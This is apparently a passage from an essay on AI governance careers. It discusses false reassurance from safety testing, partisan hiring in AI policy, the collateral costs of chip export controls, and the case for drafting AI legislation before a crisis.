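80,000 Hours warns that people in government can make matters worse by giving false reassurance, by tying AI safety to one political camp, or by suppressing technology that would do a lot of good. It considers government work riskier than think tank work because a bad law is much harder to reverse than a bad report.

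Ordinary work that looks competent can give false reassurance. An export control officer who is fooled by dummy servers may end suspicions that would have lasted without the visit. A testing institute's results can also mislead if a minister restates "we found no danger in ten attempts" as "the model is safe". An adviser can prevent some of this by writing down what evidence would change the conclusion.

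Hiring can make AI governance partisan, and someone who moves from a Democratic White House to an AI company may find both parties unwelcoming. Anthropic annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI by recruiting several former Biden staff in 2025, according to Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. The company was later close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, maintains a list of more than 100 former senior Biden officials who joined the AI industry (Beaty, 2026, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*), and wants the next Democratic administration to keep such people out of AI policy jobs.

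The chip controls also show how a policy can block useful technology. Ball argues that they mostly affect ordinary consumer and business uses of AI, since the Chinese military would get what it needed anyway. Chhabra accepts that there will be "some collateral impact" but thinks the military risk justifies it. Neither can prove his case, but officials who draft such rules should at least estimate the losses to hospitals, schools and small companies as well as to chipmakers.

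### Draft law before a crisis

After the November 2026 elections, Wiblin argued that many people should be writing legislation for a crisis that hasn't happened. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans to override a veto. He expects that only another shock could produce a veto-proof majority for strong rules. Lawmakers might then be 10 or 100 times more willing to act, but many would be new to the subject and have only days or weeks to choose a bill.

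The 2022 chip controls support his view. Officials had prepared them for well over a year before the tension over Taiwan made them urgent. "We had the rule ready and we decided to execute it," said Alan Estevez, then head of BIS. The USA PATRIOT Act is a less comforting precedent. Congress passed it six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and it included surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years. Having a text ready made the law easier to pass without making it wise, and some of those powers lasted for nearly two decades.

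The case for present work is that it can help even without a disaster. Wiblin himself thinks Congress could soon pass stronger chip enforcement and protection against the theft of AI models, and fund CAISI through a bill that the president would find hard to veto. If there is a 30% chance of a suitable crisis within two years and a 10% chance that Congress would then use a particular draft, its author has a 3% chance of influencing the law. A licensing officer decides cases every week, though each matters far less than such a law.

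Most people new to the field should probably start by working on existing rules, because that work teaches them what a good draft needs. For example, a bill that requires companies to report serious incidents within 24 hours has to specify who responds overnight, what the first notice must contain and which agency can order a system shut down. Someone who has spent a year receiving such reports in California could write those clauses quickly and would know which ones companies had misunderstood the first time.
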